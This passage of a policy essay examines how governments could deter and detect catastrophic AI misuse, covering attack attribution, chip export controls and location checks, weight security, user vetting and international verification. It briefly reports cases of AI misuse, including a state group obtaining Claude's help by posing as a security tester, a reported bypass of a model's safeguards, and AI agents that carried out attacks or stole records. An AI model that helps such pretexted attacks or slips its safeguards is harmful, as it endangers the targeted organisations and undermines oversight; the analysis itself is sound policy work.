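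Governments have been less consistent about punishing suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading Pakistani nuclear scientist, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After the sales became public, Pakistan pardoned Khan, and the United States did not punish Pakistan because it needed the country's help in Afghanistan. The former US diplomat Robert Gallucci proposed extending the threat of retaliation to states that let nuclear material leak through carelessness. But a government that feared retaliation might hide a theft when other countries most needed to know about it.

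A developer that publishes a model's weights resembles a supplier of uranium in some ways, but it is easier to identify. Everyone knows who released the model, whereas a secret shipment of uranium would need tracing. A government may share the responsibility. Beijing can block the release of Chinese models, so it could not easily claim that it had no control over one.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A state that gives a bomb to terrorists chooses the recipient and knows its purpose, while a developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to researchers, companies and criminals alike. Investigators may not know which model an attacker used, and if several would have worked, they can't say that one release made the attack possible. A threat of military retaliation over a published model would also not be credible, especially against a nuclear power. American companies publish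 weights too, so the United States would be condemning its own conduct unless it first agreed on a threshold for dangerous models.

Smaller penalties are more believable. A government could sue a careless developer, bar it from its market or stop selling it chips. But no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $65 billion and a court would hold it responsible half the time, its expected loss is only $325 million, about 3% of the expected harm. Liability would encourage some caution, but far less than the danger justifies. A penalty imposed after a release can influence only later releases.

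### Tracing an AI-assisted cyberattack

To identify attackers, investigators have traditionally looked for reused code, familiar servers, working hours and language mistakes. They have also treated great skill as a sign that a state was responsible, but AI makes that clue less reliable. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate another country's coding style, which could lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong government.

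The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, did not know either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July for help in revoking some stolen credentials. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face said it had already revoked them. OpenAI went public the next day, according to Fortune (2026), but a hostile actor would have had no reason to admit responsibility.

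That same month, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems over about four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop attributed the attack to suspected Chinese hackers. The Israeli security company Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, and the language in them suggested a Chinese-speaking operator, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. TechRadar notes that the evidence is consistent with a mainland Chinese operator but does not identify a group or show that a state ordered the attack. This evidence may be enough for a diplomatic protest, but it is a weak basis for military retaliation.

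When China-linked groups used Claude in a large operation in 2025, they left records with Anthropic. They would not have left such records if they had run an open-weight model privately. Lee adds that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models, so even attackers who use a hosted Chinese service may escape notice.

AI agents can also hide the people who direct them. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts. But someone must still rent computers, choose targets and collect the proceeds, and investigators can look for traces of those people, as they did with QTFY. Governments would also put far more intelligence work into investigating a catastrophic attack than the theft of personnel files, so these cases probably understate how often they would find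 the culprit.

### Tracing a pathogen

After a biological attack, investigators must first establish that there was an attack. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, and about 750 people fell ill. Health officials initially blamed food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his own followers. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from infected animals or a laboratory.

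The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously deliberate, yet the FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins as the culprit, and he died before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Investigators had an unusual advantage, because few people had both the skill and access to the right strain.

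AI could remove that advantage. Under the central values in Righetti's model, about 120,000 people could carry out an attack today, and about 1.1 million could once AI passes both of the model's thresholds. Investigators would have about nine times as many potential suspects, many with no laboratory job or publications to connect them to the pathogen.

Better tools could help investigators identify who made a biological weapon. Genetic engineers tend to reuse favourite DNA parts and methods, and software can often identify a laboratory from these habits. The software works best for laboratories whose earlier designs are on record, so it would be less useful against an amateur or someone who copied a natural virus exactly. Records of DNA orders and equipment sales may be more helpful, because investigators can use them to trace materials to a buyer.

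A quick investigation matters less for punishment than for stopping an outbreak, since a state might fear retaliation even if proof took years. But a long investigation gives a guilty government time to destroy evidence and blame someone else, and its leaders may expect to be out of power by the end.

### How much risk deterrence could remove

Nobody can count the attacks that deterrence has prevented. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how the value of deterrence depends on who the attackers are.

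| Source | Expected catastrophes per year without threats | Share that threats prevent | Expected catastrophes per year with threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 0.05 | 90% | 0.005 |
| Groups with territory or sponsors | 0.02 | 50% | 0.010 |
| Apocalyptic groups and lone attackers | 0.03 | 5% | 0.0285 |
| Total | 0.10 | 57% | 0.0435 |

In this example, threats of punishment cut the ten-year risk from 63% to 35%. Apocalyptic groups and lone attackers cause less than a third of the risk without threats, but about two-thirds of what remains. If AI then tripled the danger from them and changed nothing else, the ten-year risk would return to 63% despite the threats. Stronger punishment would barely lower it, because most of the remaining attackers do not respond to threats. Halving the apocalyptic groups' and lone attackers' chance of success through denial would lower the risk to 44%.

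## Whether chips, models and users can be monitored

Threats do little to stop people with nothing to lose, so keeping a capability from them depends on detecting their attempts to get it. Governments and companies can detect an attempt when someone buys chips, tries to copy a model's weights or sends requests to a hosted model. Most of these chances for detection disappear once a developer publishes the weights.

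### Export controls and smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chips suit this kind of control because an order for tens of thousands is hard to hide. The essay *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) rejects export controls on AI models but accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China down.

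US rules on chip exports change often. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced caps on chip sales to many countries, and in May it dropped them. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The same month, the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

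Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country and then send them on. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because investigators see only the shipments that somebody reports or intercepts.

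Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China.

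Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The investigation continues. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

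The 140,000 smuggled chips in the middle estimate would fill one very large training cluster or 17,500 eight-chip servers. One such server can run GLM-5.3 if it has enough memory. Controls that stop most smuggling could therefore hold back a national training project but barely affect a small group.

The effect of export controls is disputed even for China. CEPA, a Washington research institute, points out that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei can produce only a fraction of the advanced chips that American companies can. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model much more cheaply than its American competitors. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. These claims can all be true if scarce chips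 mainly limit how many large models China can train and how many people can use them. A single efficient developer can still publish a dangerous model.

### Checking where a chip is

Export officials usually lose track of a chip after it is sold. According to Chatham House, the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A server in Singapore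 can therefore confirm that a chip is nearby, but a late reply does not prove that the chip is in China.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software for checking a chip's location. A compulsory version would mostly catch companies that resell chips in bulk, because hundreds of chips replying late or not at all would give inspectors a reason to visit. It would work less well for chips that owners keep offline, and it would depend on nobody copying a chip's secret key. Many older chips would also go unchecked unless their owners installed new software.

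Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without moving any hardware, and Mollman reports that US lawmakers have raised this concern. Stopping such rentals would require data centre owners to check their customers.

### Guarding the weights

An attacker who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training one. In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 ways to steal weights. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop:

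| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

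Level 3 would stop most small actors and comes closest to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, although a rich terrorist group could have more resources than level 3 is designed to withstand. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from government security agencies. A hostile state could still steal a model from a developer at level 3. The theft would add one dangerous holder if the state kept the model to itself, but potentially millions if the state published it or lost control of it.

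Many of RAND's measures reduce the number of people and machines that can reach the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. At one megabyte a second, copying it would take almost nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash would take less than four days, so the limit offers less protection as smaller models become more capable.

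RAND defined the attackers for its security levels before AI agents could do much of the hacking. If ten criminals with good agents can now do the work of a hundred specialists, a company that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer be safe from criminals. The levels are more useful if testers regularly attack companies' defenses with the best available models.

No level protects against distillation, or stops another developer from training an equally capable model and publishing it.

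### Checking who the users are

A developer that hosts its own model can ask users for identification, give some of them more access than others, and look for signs of misuse. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document to use certain models through its API. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it doesn't reveal what a user intends to do. An attacker with a clean record or a stolen identity can still pass the check.

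Vetted access adds a check on whether someone has a good reason to use a dangerous ability. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Such a system would stop most amateurs, but not an insider at an approved organisation.

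Misuse detection looks for dangerous patterns across a user's requests. Its main problem is that attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning serious harm, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be dangerous. If the service instead limited its most dangerous answers to 50,000 vetted users, five of them attackers, the detector would flag about 55 accounts, and about one in 12 would be dangerous. Vetting makes detection far more practical, because investigators can look at every case.

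Intent is also hard to infer. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. According to the essay on Washington's controls, the group got Claude's help by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each cycle. The essay concludes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody can tell attack from defence from a single request, but Anthropic did eventually find the operation.

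The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, argues that policymakers overrate chip controls and underrate controls on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. That is probably right for preventing misuse by small actors, who need access to a model far more than a large supply of chips. But it applies only while the best model for their purpose is one that a company hosts.

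### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to hosted models by nationality. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users, so it disabled both models worldwide but kept its other models available.

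The government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Before the release, the company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, AISI and others. Nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

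Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, whom the government presumably wanted to help. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although it had completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The essay on Washington's controls argues that the order therefore did little for national security. Within days, anyone could also download the less capable GLM-5.2.

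Commerce soon began to ease the ban. On 26 June it allowed a short list of American companies, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, according to NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*. The same week, OpenAI said it had let the government vet the companies that would get its newest model.

On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search its models for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). This settlement targets dangerous behaviour rather than nationality, so it is much better suited to catching the few users who pose a threat, though it depends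 on the developer noticing them.

After the case, Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey a similar order without shutting everyone out. But the company would also hold more personal data that someone could steal, and the checks would not stop a hostile American citizen.

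### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals from everywhere. It also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

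The main dispute is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. That rule could plausibly apply to a foreign employee who works directly with a model's weights, but a customer only sends a question and receives an answer. Tech Policy Press notes that the weights stay in the United States, so only access to the capability crosses the border.

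The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Commerce treated this remote access as a release. Harvard Law Review finds this hard to reconcile with the department's earlier position. In 2016 Commerce said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Commerce could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not treat sharing that version as releasing the source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a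 controlled item. This theory would support controls on detailed weapons advice much better than it would support an order covering every possible answer.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the requirement a week later. The settlement did not establish whether access to a hosted model is an export, so another administration could try to impose the same requirement. Congress could remove the doubt by giving officials a specific power over hosted models, with limits on when they may use it.

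### What remains after publication

Published models are even harder for export officials to control. Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. If access to a hosted model needed a licence but a published copy of it did not, the law would be stricter on the version from which the developer can still ban dangerous users, and it could give companies a reason to publish their models.

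Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising are those before publication: the supply of chips for large training runs, the security of unpublished weights, and the decision to publish. Officials can identify the few companies involved at each. Controls at these points don't help with models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3.

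Requiring a licence to download a published model would not work well either. Just Security says that developers would have to check everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access, and that such controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

Governments can still pressure businesses that offer published models as a service. An article in Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations wrote a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, and OpenAI signed it days later, according to CEPA. Liability would make hosted copies less convenient and might persuade hosts to add misuse filters, but it would not affect someone running a private copy.

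Large published models need expensive hardware to run, so companies that rent out chips might catch some attackers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models. Only the identity check would help catch someone who just wants to run a model. A cloud company can't tell from a rental of eight chips whether the customer is a hospital or a terrorist, and it would lose the trust of honest customers if it inspected everyone's work. Rental checks will no longer help when a dangerous model can run on a home computer.

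Most other options have to be used before a model is released. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for better technical safeguards, common standards and a better-prepared society. Governments can also monitor the other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA.

Publishing a model's weights can reduce the benefit of monitoring hosted models, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the earlier example, small actors cause an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year, which gives a ten-year risk of 63%. If 60% of the danger comes from people using hosted models, and monitoring stops nine-tenths of their attacks, the risk falls to 37%. If an equally good open model then appears and half of those people switch to it, the risk rises to 52%, even though monitoring still stops nine-tenths of attacks that use hosted models.

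### How rival governments could check on each other

Rules for a country's own companies can't reassure its rivals. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying but wouldn't want to reveal its own models or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how countries could check compliance without such disclosures when AI development or deployment uses thousands of advanced chips. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices that inspectors attach to the hardware, and three rely on people.

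Governments would start by declaring their large data centres. Other countries could look for undeclared ones by using satellites and monitoring electricity use and construction. They would also need to track chips from the factory onwards, so that they would notice if a shipment went missing. Inspectors would then visit declared sites and compare the chips there with the records.

Baker and colleagues also consider ways to check what chips are doing, since counting them does not reveal this. A chip could produce a signed certificate describing the work it has done. A network tap could record the data passing between chips, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work on a trusted computer. If the results differed from the record, the owner might be hiding something. This check requires the computation to give the same result each time, which is difficult when many chips work together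 and small rounding differences arise. Sensors that measure power use could also reveal computing that the owner did not report.

People can expose projects that monitoring equipment misses. A secret data centre needs engineers, managers and suppliers, and one of them may talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in an authoritarian country would face much greater risks than a banker in New York, so money alone might not be enough.

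On-site inspection also has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has used that power, so nobody knows whether a major state would open a sensitive military site to inspectors.

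### How ready these checks are

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use all six layers to verify an agreement, but their technical proposals have unsolved problems. Inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips or the monitoring devices, and the host country would have to trust that the devices were not being used to steal its secrets. Methods that depend on people could be used sooner, because governments already have inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblower programmes.

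A halt to dangerous AI would require verifying limits on research that improves AI algorithms. Scher looks at this harder problem and lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring known organisations, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for preventing the spread of algorithms and of AI that can do AI research. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher says some of the mechanisms are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

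Monitoring researchers is feasible at first, because probably only tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable systems. Scher informally expects a ban to cut their work to 1–10% of its previous level, since most people and companies obey the law. But about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent to develop, an amount of computing Scher calls "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea works in a large model often takes far more computing, which gives inspectors another chance to find the project.

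AI that can do the research itself would make secret projects harder to find, because it can replace staff who might have revealed them. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. But this helps only if inspectors know where the systems are running.

### Why small uses escape

The large gap between training a model and using one limits every form of monitoring. The power figures here are rough estimates that include the rest of the server:

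| Activity | Chips | Power | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 operations in 12 days | 100,000 H100s | About 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, staff |
| Further training with 10^22 operations in a week | 16 H100s | About 20 kilowatts | Purchase or rental records |
| Running GLM-5.3 at 8 bits per weight | 8 H200s | About 10 kilowatts | Purchase or rental records |

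Inspections also have trouble detecting small diversions. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and inspectors check 300 at random. If 1,000 are missing, the inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering that some are gone. If only 16 are missing, the chance is about 5%, and raising it to 95% would mean checking about 17,000 chips. Although 1,000 chips would not be enough to train a frontier model quickly, 16 are enough to run several published models.

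Using several checks helps only if each has a reasonable chance of working. If six independent checks each had a 50% chance of finding a large secret project, together they would find it 98% of the time. But if each had a 5% chance of finding someone running a model on one server, all six would miss that person about three-quarters of the time.

Falling costs also increase the number of places to watch, as Toner argues. Suppose the world has ten clusters with at least 100,000 chips, and that each tenfold cut in the size threshold covers ten times as many clusters. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors would then have to watch about 800 clusters instead of ten. To cover everyone who could run a model on eight chips,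 they would have to watch 125,000 clusters. Better monitoring technology could make each check cheaper, but checks on that scale would reach ordinary universities and businesses.

A rule against publishing dangerous weights would be easier to verify in one respect, because everyone can see when weights have been published and no one has to inspect a data centre to find out. But by then people have copies, so governments would need to agree on tests to run before release and share enough of the results to trust each other's decisions. China already requires a security assessment before public AI products can launch, and the US government vetted access to several models in 2026. Each government could therefore start with powers it already uses at home, though neither has let the other check how it uses them.
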